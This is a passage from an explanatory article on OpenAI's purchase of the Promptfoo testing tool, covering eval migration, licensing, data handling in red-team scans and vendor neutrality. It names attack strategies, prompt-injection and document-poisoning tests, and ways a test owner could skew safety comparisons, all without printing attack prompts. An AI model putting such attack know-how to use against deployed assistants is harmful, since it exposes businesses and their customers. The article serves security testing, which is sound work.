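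OpenAI may still offer a hosted alternative. In late November, its documentation recommended Datasets, a newer feature for developing tests in the browser, to people new to evals. But in its list of retirements, OpenAI gave only Promptfoo as the replacement, and it hasn't made clear how much of Datasets will remain after the dashboard closes.

Teams also lose the ability to repeat a past run at the press of a button. A results file from September can show that the refund agent passed 47 of 50 cases, but it can't rerun those cases on today's agent. Teams that didn't download their results before the shutdown may have lost those too.

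### Moving one evaluation

OpenAI's tutorial for hosted Evals is a good example to convert. A model sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other", and a grader checks whether its answer exactly matches a label that a person has chosen. The developer uploaded the tickets and labels as a data file, then named the prompt and the model in the request that started the run. In Promptfoo, all of this can go in one configuration file:

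```yaml
prompts:
  - file://classify_ticket.json       # the old instructions and message
providers:
  - id: openai:responses:gpt-6-astra  # the model in the old run
    config:
      reasoning:
        effort: low
defaultTest:
  assert:
    - type: equals                    # replaces the old grader
      value: '{{correct_label}}'
tests:                                # replaces the uploaded data
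  - vars:
      ticket_text: "My monitor won't turn on!"
      correct_label: Hardware
  - vars:
      ticket_text: "I'm in vim and I can't quit!"
      correct_label: Software
  - vars:
      ticket_text: "Best restaurants in Cleveland?"
      correct_label: Other
```

The tutorial's JavaScript version sets the model's reasoning effort to low. A team that leaves this out could get different answers and blame the new tool. The prompt file should also keep the instructions and the ticket as separate messages, as the original did.

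OpenAI (2026) gives the commands for checking the file, running the tests and opening the results:

```
promptfoo validate config -c promptfooconfig.yaml
promptfoo eval -c promptfooconfig.yaml --no-cache
promptfoo view
```

The `--no-cache` option turns off the cache, so every reply is new.

If the new score differs from the old one, either the model has given different replies or the new grader scores the same replies differently. A team can separate these causes by running the new grader on the old replies. Promptfoo's `echo` provider returns whatever text it receives, so the team can use the saved replies as prompts and grade them without calling the tested model.

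The ticket sorter should get the same grades in both systems, because both graders look for an exact match. OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ, and it advises teams to check any rebuilt grader, especially an LLM judge, before relying on it. Even with the same grading instructions, the two products may use different judge models or add different wording around the instructions.

Comparing only total scores can hide disagreements between the hosted judge and the new one. Suppose the shop has 200 old replies from its refund agent, of which the hosted judge passed 180 and the new judge passes 178. The new judge could have failed 12 replies that the hosted judge passed, and passed 10 that the hosted judge failed. They would then disagree on 22 replies, or 11%. Someone at the shop should read those 22 and decide which judge was right, since the hosted judge may have been wrong more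 often. Promptfoo's `repeat` setting runs each case several times. With the cache off, this shows how often the new judge changes its verdict on the same reply.

Some teams will also have to change models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so an old file copied unchanged could include the name of a model that will soon be unavailable. If the old judge still works, it is better to move the eval with that judge and compare the grades before switching to a newer one, because changing the tool and the judge together makes it hard to tell which caused a difference.

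Newer models may also reject old settings. The sample Promptfoo file in *OpenAI's June 2026 Platform Deprecations* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, sets GPT-5.4's temperature to 0. A team that moves to GPT-6 Astra has to remove that line because, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the model doesn't accept custom temperatures.

### The missing export button

Users expected OpenAI to do more of this conversion for them. OpenAI published its migration guide on the day of the announcement, and early readers found instructions in it for exporting an eval as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user who followed the steps reported that the menu they referred to didn't exist. The only export the user could find produced a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line.

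Another forum member explained that OpenAI had two kinds of export. A Promptfoo configuration would contain the prompts, models, test cases and grading rules, everything needed to run the eval again. The JSONL file contained only the results of a completed run. The member said the user was probably exporting from the wrong page, and that some types of eval didn't support the Promptfoo export. The member also asked whether the user had the hosted product or the older code from GitHub, so their similar names may have added to the confusion.

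OpenAI later rewrote the guide but kept the date of 3 June. The new version covers "manually recreating an evaluation" and doesn't require an export feature. OpenAI may have withdrawn the export, or it may never have offered it to everyone. Either way, developers who put off the move, expecting the export button described in the first guide, had more work to do. The thread on OpenAI's forum had only six replies and 835 views, too few to estimate how many teams had the same problem.

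For three support tickets, rebuilding by hand takes a few minutes. A team with thousands of cases can convert its data file with a short script, but it still has to recreate and check each grader. OpenAI also suggests using its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Add evals to your AI application* describes a Promptfoo plugin that Codex uses to inspect an application and write tests for it. Someone should compare those tests with the old ones, since Codex could mistake a bug in the refund agent's code for intended behaviour.

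### When a release check stops running

Teams that missed the deadline may not notice that their tests didn't run. Gonzales warns that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than a bad answer, especially if the release pipeline still reports success.

Suppose the shop's pipeline runs 50 refund cases on OpenAI's platform before each release, and its script blocks the release if any case fails. After the shutdown, the request to start the run returns an error instead of results. A script that looks for failed cases without checking for the error finds none and lets the release through, even if the new version of the agent would refund every pair of shoes, however old.

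During the read-only month before the shutdown, OpenAI's platform probably refused to start new runs after 31 October, because a run has to save new results. The old results remained available, so a script that looked up the most recent run would have kept finding one from October. It could then have approved a developer's November change based on a test of the previous version.

Moving to Promptfoo doesn't remove the danger. Promptfoo's sample release script excludes calls that never complete from the pass rate, so if the file names a retired model and none of the 50 calls completes, the script divides zero by zero. Whether the release goes ahead then depends on how the script handles that error.

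A safer script checks that the tests ran. It can block the release unless it finds 50 new results for the current version of the agent, with no errors. The shop can also add a case that should always fail, such as one that expects the agent to approve a refund on shoes bought ten years ago. A working run would then have 51 results, including that failure, and the script should block the release if the failure is missing.

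## What the open-source licence guarantees

When OpenAI closed Evals, developers lost a service that ran only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can't close Promptfoo's free program in the same way, because its MIT licence lets anyone who has downloaded the program keep running it.

### What users may do with the code

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the code, or combine it with other software, without paying a fee. The shop could add a check for its loyalty scheme, run the changed program every night and keep the change private. It could also sell its version to other shops.

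The licence's only condition is that every copy of the program, or of any substantial part of it, must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The shop can meet this condition by leaving the licence file in place when it passes the program on.

The licence provides the software "as is", without a warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any damage. If a faulty Promptfoo grader passed a shop's refund agent, and the agent then paid out $50,000 in error, the shop would probably have no claim against OpenAI. A shop that paid for Promptfoo might have one, depending on its contract.

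Lawyers sometimes debate whether an owner can withdraw a free licence such as MIT. The MIT licence has no end date or cancellation clause, but unlike Apache 2.0, another common licence, it doesn't include the word "irrevocable". The question hardly matters in practice for Promptfoo. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, had counted 411 published versions by the start of June 2026, and many copies are on machines that OpenAI doesn't control. OpenAI would have to find the people using those copies and persuade a court that they must stop, even though they had relied on a written permission.

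The licence does not guarantee the same rights to future versions. OpenAI could release next year's version under terms that forbid commercial use, or stop publishing the code. The shop would keep its rights to this year's version but get none to the new one.

Outside contributors normally keep the copyright in code they wrote, but the MIT licence lets anyone, including OpenAI, put that code into a closed product. OpenAI can therefore also improve Promptfoo's attacks for Frontier without publishing the improvements. Under a "copyleft" licence such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it open, OpenAI would have to get the contributors' consent or replace their code before distributing a closed version.

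### What stays under the owner's control

The licence doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the program, and a program that calls other companies' models needs constant repairs. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, for example, a contributor had to remove a limit on reply length from Promptfoo's requests to the model, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo*. The shop could keep an old copy for years and use it to test old models until their makers retired them, but it might have to make repairs like this one itself.

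The licence doesn't mention trademarks, so people who copy the code don't get permission to call the copy Promptfoo. The owner also controls the name in the public registries where developers get the program. Anyone who types `npm install -g promptfoo` gets the version OpenAI has approved, and a rival version would need a different name and a different command.

Anyone may propose a change to the official code, but the owner decides who can accept it. In June, Ecosyste.ms listed a file that assigns reviewers to parts of the code, but no roadmap or governance file explaining how the project makes decisions. If OpenAI turned down a contributor's fix for a competitor's model, the contributor would have no formal way to appeal.

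The licence also does not cover anything Promptfoo never released, such as the servers that generate most of the attacks. It gives users no right to the code for adaptive guardrails, which Sacra describes as turning the weaknesses found in a scan into rules that block similar messages in live use. This feature is apparently part of the paid platform.

### What OpenAI and the founders promised

OpenAI and the founders made several commitments about the free program on 9 March. None of them has the legal force of the licence.

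| Commitment | Source | Status | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may use, change and sell the released code | MIT licence | Legally binding | Future versions |
| "we will continue building the open-source project" | OpenAI | Promise | How much work, for how long and under which licence |
| "Promptfoo will remain open source" | Webster and D'Angelo | Promise | Whether new features go into the free program |
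| "We will continue to maintain the open-source suite" | Webster and D'Angelo | Promise | How many people will work on it |
| "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models" | Webster and D'Angelo | Promise | Which suppliers, and how soon after a new model comes out |

Only Promptfoo's founders have committed to supporting other companies' models. They did so before the sale closed, while they still ran an independent company, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't repeat the commitment.

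These statements would be hard to enforce because they don't specify an amount of work or a period of time. One bug fix a year might count as "building". The notice in Promptfoo's README that the project "remains open source and MIT licensed" is more precise, but it describes only the current licence, and OpenAI could edit the notice when it changed the licence. The promises still have some value, since users would notice a broken one and could trust OpenAI less the next time it bought a company.

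### Could users copy the code and carry on?

A common answer to worries about a new owner is that users can fork the code, meaning that other people can develop an independent copy under a new name. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, quotes this argument from Douglas Creager, an engineer at Astral, an open-source company that OpenAI also agreed to buy in March. Creager wrote that permissive licences make the worst case "fork and move on" rather than the loss of the software.

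A fork of Promptfoo can work only if the public code is sufficient, enough capable maintainers join the fork, and users move to it.

The code is enough for most evals. For red teaming, a fork would have to replace the Promptfoo servers that generate attacks, probably with a model that each team chooses.

The argument is weakest on who would maintain the project. AppSecSanta counts 394 contributors and 2,663 forks, but both figures overstate how many people could take over. A fork on GitHub is any personal copy, and many people make one just to propose a single change.

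The changelogs for the four releases from 0.118.0 to 0.118.3, from around September 2025, list 53 changes, excluding those by automated accounts. Seven regular contributors made 50 of them. Newcomers made the other three, one of which corrected the price of an Anthropic model. Accounts that appear to belong to Webster and D'Angelo made 32 of the changes. Changes vary a lot in size, so these counts are only a rough measure of who did the work, but they suggest that a handful of people knew the code well.

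Most of those people presumably went to OpenAI with the company. They could resign and work on a fork, and California law makes it hard for employers to forbid that. But someone would have to pay them, or they would have to work on it in their spare time.

Two earlier forks solved this problem in different ways. Hudson, a program that builds and tests code automatically, was also under the MIT licence when Oracle bought its owner, Sun Microsystems, in 2010. Hudson's creator, Kohsuke Kawaguchi, left Oracle that year and joined a smaller company that supported the project. After a dispute with Oracle over control of the project and its name, the community voted in January 2011 to continue it as Jenkins. Most users followed, and Hudson eventually closed.

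In 2021, Elastic stopped releasing its search engine, Elasticsearch, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. That prompted Amazon's cloud business to fork the program as OpenSearch, according to ToolHalla, a blog about AI tools. Amazon was already selling Elasticsearch as a service, so it had customers to keep and engineers to assign to the fork. Elastic kept many of its users, and both versions are still in use.

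Promptfoo has no obvious equivalent of Amazon. Anthropic and other model makers have reason to want the program maintained, but a fork run by one of them would, like OpenAI's version, belong to a company that sells models.

Users could switch to a fork of Promptfoo fairly easily. Unlike a search engine, which holds a company's data, Promptfoo mostly uses configuration files that a fork could read unchanged. Users would mainly have to edit the command that installs the program. But they would first have to hear about the fork, and they might move to another product, such as Langfuse, instead.

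Both earlier forks followed an open break with the owner. A fork of Promptfoo would be quite likely if OpenAI suddenly banned commercial use of new versions, but much less likely if it gradually moved the staff to Frontier and took a month or two longer to support each competitor's model. The free program would then get worse, but users might never have a clear occasion to leave.

In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one developer makes a similar point about Astral's tools. The developer sees no need to fork them now, because Astral puts in far more paid work than a fork could, but worries that everyone on the team could be moved elsewhere and that problems would follow. The right to fork would remain, but the fork would start without the people who know the code best.

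### The project since March

OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed the licence. In June, Ecosyste.ms listed both the code and the installable package under the MIT licence, and a copy of Promptfoo's README from August still describes the project as MIT licensed.

Releases have continued too. Version 0.121.13 came out on 28 May, and Agent Security Index lists another release on 25 October, more than seven months after the deal.

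Work may have slowed. The official repository contained 8,187 commits, or saved changes, in April, and a copy in another GitHub account contained 8,699 in August. That is about 130 a month, compared with an average of about 230 over the project's first three years. But the copy may have been out of date, in which case the true figure for August was higher. Commits also vary in size, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI has reduced its effort.

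Support for new models is a more direct test of the founders' promise. Before the deal, Promptfoo quickly added support for new models from different suppliers. Its *Release Notes* (2026) list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as additions in November 2025 alone.

Promptfoo apparently continued to add competitors' models after the deal. AppSecSanta reports that version 0.121.6 added Claude Opus 4.7 and version 0.121.9 added GPT-5.5. Both versions came out before the 28 May release. Two models are too few to show whether Promptfoo treats their suppliers equally. A fair comparison would measure how many days after each model's launch Promptfoo began to support it.

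It is less clear whether OpenAI accepts as much code from outsiders as Promptfoo did. The README still invited contributions in April, but that doesn't show that anyone reviews them. The total of 394 contributors includes everyone since 2023, so it doesn't show recent activity. A user could check GitHub for how many accepted changes came from people outside OpenAI and how long each one took to be accepted.

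OpenAI also has a practical reason to maintain the free program, having recommended it to former Evals users. That doesn't guarantee OpenAI will maintain it, since the company had promoted Evals too.

### Astral, ten days later

On 19 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral, which makes open-source tools for Python, one of the most widely used programming languages. Astral's best-known tool, uv, installs Python and the packages a project needs. According to Willison, it had more than 126 million downloads in the previous month. Astral also makes Ruff, which checks and formats code, and ty, which finds where a program uses the wrong type of data.

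OpenAI wrote that it "plans to support Astral's open source products" after the sale, which is slightly weaker than its statement that it "will continue building" Promptfoo. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, went further than Promptfoo's founders by promising in Astral's announcement to "keep building in the open". A company can keep its code open source while developing it in private and publishing only finished versions, so Marsh's promise also covers how the work happens. Like the Promptfoo commitments, it has no legal force.

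Astral's tools may be easier to fork. Armin Ronacher, whose Python tool Astral took over and largely merged into uv, called uv "very forkable" in 2024. ToolHalla reports that more than 500 people have contributed to uv, but that a small group of experts makes the main design decisions. The same seems to be true of Promptfoo.

Willison was optimistic about the Astral team but warned that a company that buys a product and its team may later keep only the team. He also noted that neither company's announcement mentioned pyx, Astral's private package registry for organisations, and that OpenAI had little record of looking after open-source projects it had bought.

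That record is still short. Astral released a major new version of uv on 28 July (*Release 0.12.0*, 2026), so public development continued for at least four months after the announcement. However, the sale needed regulatory approval, and the two companies were to remain separate until it closed. If the sale was still pending in July, the release is not evidence of how OpenAI acts as an owner.

OpenAI has kept buying companies of this kind. On 4 November, it announced it would acquire Pierre Computer Company, whose open-source tools for browsing files and reviewing changes were already part of the Codex app.

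OpenAI took a different approach with OpenClaw, another open-source project. Willison reports that OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, while the project was to move to a foundation. A foundation can own a project's name, publish rules for accepting changes and give outside contributors a vote. The MIT licence provides none of these. OpenAI doesn't appear to have offered Promptfoo's users a similar arrangement.

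## Hosted services and the data they receive

The MIT licence covers the program on a user's machine but not Promptfoo's servers, which generate and grade many of the attacks in a red team scan. An OpenAI company now runs those servers. If the shop's refund agent uses a competitor's model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the shop may want to know which of the agent's replies reach the servers.

### What is free and what costs money

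Promptfoo uses an open core business model, giving away a basic program under an open licence and selling further features or services. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists three versions. The free Community version includes every evaluation feature and up to 10,000 red teaming probes a month. Enterprise adds a shared dashboard, continuous monitoring, staff permissions and a higher probe limit, and Promptfoo runs it for the customer. On-Prem has the same features as Enterprise but runs on the customer's own infrastructure. Neither paid version has a public price.

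Users of the free program can also have Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks or grade the replies. These hosted services are free within the monthly limit.

Promptfoo says it limits probes because some plugins need model calls. But it also counts probes from users who pay for their own model calls or run a model on their own machine. The limit saves the company little in those cases, so it is probably also meant to move heavy users to Enterprise, where they can buy more probes.

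### Who writes the attacks and who grades the replies

In every setup, the user's machine sends the attacks to the target and receives the replies. If the refund agent runs on Claude, its calls to the model also send the conversation to Anthropic.

If the machine has no model key, Promptfoo's servers normally write the attacks and grade the replies. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* describes what the servers receive. To get an attack, the program sends them the agent's purpose, the plugin settings and the user's email address. After the refund agent replies, the program sends them the attack, the reply and the grading criteria to grade the reply. Access keys stored in the machine's settings stay on the machine, as do the user's files unless the prompts include them.

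If the shop uses its own OpenAI key, most of this work goes through its OpenAI account. Promptfoo's servers then usually receive only usage statistics, but OpenAI receives the attacks and Claude's replies through its API. OpenAI also receives Claude's and Gemini's replies in the earlier eval, which uses GPT-6 Sol to judge them. In both cases, OpenAI would receive this data no matter who owned Promptfoo.

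An OpenAI key doesn't keep everything away from Promptfoo's servers:

- Many plugins and strategies work only with those servers.
- Hosted generation becomes the default again if the developer logs in to Promptfoo Cloud, the company's online service.
- The command `promptfoo redteam poison`, which creates tampered documents for testing, always sends the complete documents to Promptfoo.

The shop can keep the replies away from OpenAI's API by naming another supplier's model, or one on its own machine, in the `redteam.provider` setting. Promptfoo's documentation describes this setting as controlling both attack writing and grading on one page, but only grading on another. The shop could find out which is correct by checking which addresses the program contacts during a trial scan.

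Promptfoo's On-Prem version can run on a network with no outside connection. Models on the customer's own network then write all the attacks and grade all the replies, and nothing goes to Promptfoo. An agent that calls Claude over the internet wouldn't work there, so the shop would have to allow that one connection.

The free program can come close if the shop uses a local model for every job and blocks other connections. It would lose every test that needs Promptfoo's servers, and Promptfoo warns that the remaining attacks may be lower quality.

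### When the developer has a Codex login

Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex SDK* explains that on a machine with no model key, the program can use a Codex login for its default attack writing and grading. The developer must have signed in with a ChatGPT account and installed the Codex SDK, a separate package that lets other programs run Codex.

The attacks and Claude's replies then go to OpenAI through the developer's ChatGPT account, unless Promptfoo finds a key that takes priority over the Codex login. If a colleague with neither a key nor a Codex login runs the same file, the replies go to Promptfoo's servers. As with evals, naming the grader in the configuration file avoids this uncertainty.

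### Tests that need Promptfoo's servers

Promptfoo marks the plugins that use its servers in the free version. They make up 115 of the 157 plugins, or 73%.

| Category | Plugins | Need Promptfoo's servers | Examples that need them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brand | 14 | 8 | Endorsing competitors, going off topic |
| Compliance and legal | 42 | 38 | Illegal activity, rules on housing, finance and insurance |
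| Datasets of existing attacks | 11 | 0 | None |
| Security and access control | 58 | 43 | Other customers' records, indirect prompt injection, all coding agent tests |
| Trust and safety | 30 | 26 | Hate speech, self-harm, bias, medical errors |
| Custom tests | 2 | 0 | None |

The true number may be 119, because *Data Handling and Privacy* also lists the four e-commerce plugins as server-only, but the plugin list does not mark them that way.

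At least nine strategies also need the servers: Hydra, GOAT and Goblin, which attack over several messages, and the meta, composite, Likert, citation, GCG and audio strategies. Meta and composite are two of the three default strategies, so a team that accepts the defaults will use Promptfoo's servers even if it uses its own key.

### What the refund agent's scan would send

If the shop in the earlier example ran its scan with its own OpenAI key, Promptfoo's servers would still write the attacks aimed at other customers' records or staff-only actions. They might also write the attacks from the two e-commerce plugins.

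Hydra would send much more, because it bases each message on the agent's replies. Its conversations account for up to 400 of the scan's 480 probes, so most of Claude's replies could reach Promptfoo's servers even though the shop uses its own key.

The agent's replies could include real names, addresses and orders if its test copy uses real records. The shop should use invented customer records instead. The servers would still receive Claude's responses to the attacks, but OpenAI could get such responses anyway by paying to test Claude. The successful attacks may be more sensitive, since together they list ways to cheat the shop.

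Turning off remote generation would stop the hosted service from writing attacks, but the scan would lose Hydra and the two access-control plugins. It would shrink from a maximum of 480 probes to 60, or to 40 if the e-commerce plugins also stopped working. The scan could still test the 30-day refund rule, because the policy plugin can use the shop's own model. The shop could also replace Hydra with Crescendo, a strategy that makes its requests gradually more harmful over a conversation and isn't on Promptfoo's server-only list.

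If the shop used an OpenAI key, however, OpenAI would still receive the remaining attacks and replies. To prevent this, the shop would also have to choose a different model to write the attacks and grade the replies.

### Why turning off remote generation doesn't isolate the program

These settings turn off four kinds of connection:

```
export PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION=true   # hosted generation
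export PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1              # usage statistics
export PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_UPDATE=1                 # checks for new versions
export PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_SHARING=1                # shared results
```

The first setting doesn't affect the other three connections, account and licence checks, or connections to Promptfoo Cloud and any model supplier named in the configuration file. In a mid-2026 copy of its *Security Policy*, Promptfoo warns that the setting is "not a general network egress firewall", meaning it doesn't block all outgoing traffic.

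Promptfoo's set-up pages are another exception. If a developer enters the refund agent's address and access token there to test the connection, both can reach Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo advises users not to enter real secrets.

Telemetry, the automatic reporting of how people use a program, is on by default. According to Promptfoo's *Telemetry*, it records which commands and types of test a user runs and can include the user's email address, but excludes prompts, replies and test cases. The record that a user has turned telemetry off may also include an email address.

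If the program ignores one of these settings and sends data to a Promptfoo server, Promptfoo usually treats this as an ordinary bug or privacy problem, not as a security vulnerability. A company that must rule out such transfers should therefore use a firewall that allows only the connections it needs. The shop would need connections only to its agent and its grader's supplier.

Microsoft's scripting tool, GenAIScript, turns off hosted generation by default when it runs a Promptfoo scan.

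### Who controls the data and how long they keep it

Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026) is dated 13 March, four days after OpenAI announced the deal. It names Promptfoo, Inc. as the company that collects the data and mentions OpenAI only as an example of a model supplier. It also allows Promptfoo to share personal information with "affiliates or others in our corporate group", which would include OpenAI once the sale closed.

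Promptfoo's privacy notice allows it to use personal information to improve its services and for internal research. The notice neither mentions training AI models nor rules it out. OpenAI may therefore be able to obtain some of this data, but that isn't evidence that it has done so or used the data to compete with Anthropic.

The notice gives only one retention period, two weeks for results that a user chooses to share. It sets no time limit for keeping the attacks and replies that Promptfoo's servers process during a scan.

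The shop may not be able to rely on the notice anyway. The notice covers people who use Promptfoo for "personal, family or household purposes" and excludes data that Promptfoo handles for business customers. A paying customer's contract should cover that data, but a shop using the free program probably has no contract. Promptfoo's documentation still refers users of free red teaming to its privacy policy. A business using the free program should ask for written terms before sending anything sensitive.

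OpenAI's terms for its own API are clearer. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to train its models on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. Eligible API customers can also have OpenAI delete their prompts and replies as soon as it has processed each request. The shop may therefore get firmer protection by sending Claude's replies to OpenAI under the shop's own account than by using Promptfoo's free grading. The promise about training is for enterprise customers, so a developer whose scan uses a personal ChatGPT login should check that account's data settings.

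### What changed after the deal

Promptfoo has narrowed its privacy claims. In 2025, its README called the program private because it "Runs 100% locally". By April 2026, Promptfoo made that claim only for evals. It still said that users' prompts never leave their machines, which is true only if the models also run there.

Promptfoo also changed its advice on working offline. A 2025 copy of its FAQ listed five settings that would "disable all outbound network requests". In its 2026 documentation, Promptfoo warns that such settings don't guarantee isolation.

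These changes don't show that Promptfoo began collecting more data after the sale. The 2025 FAQ also said that the company collected no personally identifiable information, but by then Promptfoo had already added users' email addresses to its hosted requests. The newer documentation may just be more accurate. It isn't clear whether the README changed before or after OpenAI announced the deal.

The Codex fallback changes where some data goes. Promptfoo added support for testing Codex in December 2025, before the deal, but its documentation gives no date for the automatic use of a Codex login for grading. The configuration page still describes only the older arrangement, in which the program uses the developer's OpenAI key or, without one, Promptfoo's servers. The fallback was therefore probably added later, though it may still predate the sale.

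## Vendor neutrality: can a model maker own the test?

Even if the shop keeps every reply on its own machines, it may doubt a scan that compares GPT with Claude, because OpenAI now owns the test and sells GPT. Promptfoo's website had listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. The Next Web pointed out that such developers had adopted the program on the understanding that no single supplier owned it. "That neutrality was the product," according to TinyFish, a start-up that builds web agents.

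### Four kinds of neutrality

People who call a testing tool neutral may mean at least four different things.

| Kind | What it requires | Promptfoo before the deal | Promptfoo now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The tool can test any company's models | Yes | Yes |
| Defaults | The standard settings favour no company | No | No, though grading has become more even |
| Control | No tested company directs the tool's development | Yes | No |
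| Verdicts | Results depend only on how the target behaved | Unknown | Unknown |

A testing tool can be independent of model makers and still rely on one maker's model to judge answers. An older copy of Promptfoo's documentation, from when the company was independent, lists OpenAI's GPT-4 as the standard judge for every company's replies. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't own Langfuse, but in the sample code in Langfuse's guide for Promptfoo users, GPT-4.1 both answers the customer and grades the answer.

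Verdicts can also be fair when the owner has a stake in the outcome. One check in the refund eval passes only if the agent's decision is exactly "decline". It gives the same verdict on the same reply whoever owns Promptfoo, and anyone can confirm this by reading the file. The politeness check in the same eval, however, is graded by GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

Wide coverage is the easiest kind of neutrality to confirm, but it is poor evidence of the other kinds, because a tool could connect to 60 suppliers and still grade 59 of them too harshly.

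### The conflict of interest

The worry about OpenAI's ownership rests on three premises:

1. OpenAI gains if its models look safer than competitors' models.
2. As the owner, OpenAI can influence Promptfoo's tests, defaults and priorities.
3. Users would find it hard to notice.

If all three are true, users have reason to trust the results less than they did before March, even without any evidence of tampering.

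OpenAI does gain in some cases. If a scan finds 12 successful attacks on an agent that uses GPT and 20 on the same agent with Claude, the company building it may well choose GPT. Lenient tests could also help Frontier, since a customer whose agent passes can release it sooner.

But OpenAI also has reasons to want strict tests. It sells a red teaming service, and a customer who pays for a scan and receives an empty report may not pay again. If the tests miss a weakness in a Frontier agent, OpenAI may have to explain it to an angry customer. Tests that are too easy on every model would therefore be bad for business. The more plausible danger is that the tests will be slightly easier on OpenAI's models than on others, which matters mainly to customers choosing between suppliers.

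The second premise is true almost by definition, because OpenAI controls the official code and the servers. It is harder to say what OpenAI could do with that control.

The crudest method would be to make the hosted servers send weaker attacks to agents that use GPT. The servers would first have to identify the model, and a request for an opening attack normally doesn't name the model behind a shop's agent. But Hydra's servers receive the agent's replies, and the style of those replies might reveal the model. Promptfoo's documentation also lists a plugin designed to trick an application into revealing which model it uses.

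It would be easier for OpenAI to neglect Promptfoo's support for rival models than to sabotage it. For example, OpenAI could leave a bug in the connection to Gemini unfixed for a month without anyone writing dishonest code.

OpenAI could also improve its scores without changing the tool, by training its models on Promptfoo's attacks. Suppose GPT and Claude each fail 10% of attacks that neither company has seen, but after this training GPT fails only 4% of Promptfoo's attacks. A scan with 400 independent attacks on each model would then find about 16 failures for GPT and 40 for Claude. Chance would be unlikely to explain that gap, and Promptfoo could have judged every response correctly, but new attacks would still fool both models equally often.

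Anthropic and Google could also train their models on Promptfoo's attacks by running the free program and saving its output. But the people who design the attacks now work at OpenAI, and the founders joined partly to build their technology into its models. Training on the attacks seems the most likely way for OpenAI's ownership to distort a comparison, because OpenAI would have a good reason to do it anyway. Customers would benefit if the training also made GPT more resistant to other attacks.

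### Could users tell?

A small bias would be hard for one company using the test to detect. Suppose a GPT agent would fail 10% of attacks on a fair test but fails 8% on a biased one, while an agent using another model fails 10%. If the company runs 300 attacks on each agent, the standard error of the gap is 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself. The company would need about 3,200 attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even then, it couldn't tell from the results whether the test was biased or GPT was safer.

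A competitor could find out much more easily. Anthropic, for example, has the money to run thousands of attacks, staff to check the verdicts by hand, and a motive to publish anything suspicious. Academic researchers could do the same on a smaller scale.

Users can also inspect part of the tool. The public code contains the instructions for graders that run on the user's machine, and its history records each change. If someone added a line telling a grader to be more lenient with GPT, any user could find it. But many plugins need Promptfoo's servers, which users can't inspect. For those plugins, users can read the attacks they receive but not the instructions that produced them.

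Users also have a lot of control over what they test. In an eval, they write the cases and the criteria, so OpenAI has little opportunity to influence them. In a red team scan, users can add their own rules and grading guidance, and the guidance takes priority over Promptfoo's criteria. But most people use a red teaming tool to get attacks they wouldn't have thought of, and they depend on Promptfoo for those.

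Another reply is that cheating would destroy the tool's value once somebody discovered it. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI would rig a grader, but it is a weaker protection against gradual neglect. OpenAI also has less to lose than Promptfoo had. The start-up sold nothing else, whereas OpenAI can use the technology in Frontier even if customers of other model makers leave. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that security tests built into Frontier may be good enough for a company that uses only OpenAI's models.

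Finally, the Promptfoo team may write better tests inside a model maker, because it can talk to the researchers who trained GPT and learn where the model tends to fail. That could even make the tests harder for GPT than for Claude, at least until OpenAI fixed those weaknesses, and outsiders couldn't easily tell that either.

The suspicion therefore seems justified when Promptfoo is used to compare suppliers, but mostly misplaced for its other uses. A shop that ranks suppliers by their scan results should trust the ranking less than it would have in February. A shop that tests one agent before and after a repair has less to worry about, since a bias towards a supplier would affect both scans similarly. If the agent refunds the 45-day-old shoes, the payment record proves a weakness no matter who wrote the attack.

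### What has happened since March

The evidence so far does not suggest that OpenAI has restricted support for competitors. Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* lists Claude Opus 5.5 beside the GPT-6 models, all of which came out after the deal. Its basic example lists a Claude model first.

OpenAI also hasn't removed its own models from the list of targets. In August 2026, Promptfoo's website still had a guide to red teaming GPT, with a sample configuration that turns on tests for every category of foundation-model weakness. The guide looked neglected, because its text described GPT-4.1 but its configuration tested GPT-5.

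Comparing how much work Promptfoo does to support each supplier's models would be more informative. Its notes for one release in December 2025, before the deal, included at least nine additions for model suppliers: two each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's Azure, and one each for Google, Groq and xAI. Promptfoo's highlights for January 2026 included new connections to gateways from Vercel and Cloudflare, which pass requests on to models. Someone could count the additions in the releases since March the same way.

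Such a count could understate the support for OpenAI's models. Azure also sells access to them, so more than two of the nine additions may have helped their users. Promptfoo already did a lot of work for OpenAI's models when it was independent, presumably because many of its own users wanted it. A large share of additions for OpenAI today wouldn't by itself show favouritism, but a sharp increase after March would be worth investigating.

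TinyFish objected instead that nobody had announced a "governance firewall" between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial product. Such a barrier might give the project its own maintainers, or forbid Frontier's managers from deciding which models the project supports. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced one since.

Anthropic and Google do not appear to have commented publicly on the deal, and no large customer appears to have announced that it was leaving because of it. Companies rarely explain why they stop using a supplier, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that customers are content. Sacra predicted that the distrust would come from security and purchasing departments at companies that use several suppliers' models, but it gave no figures for lost customers.

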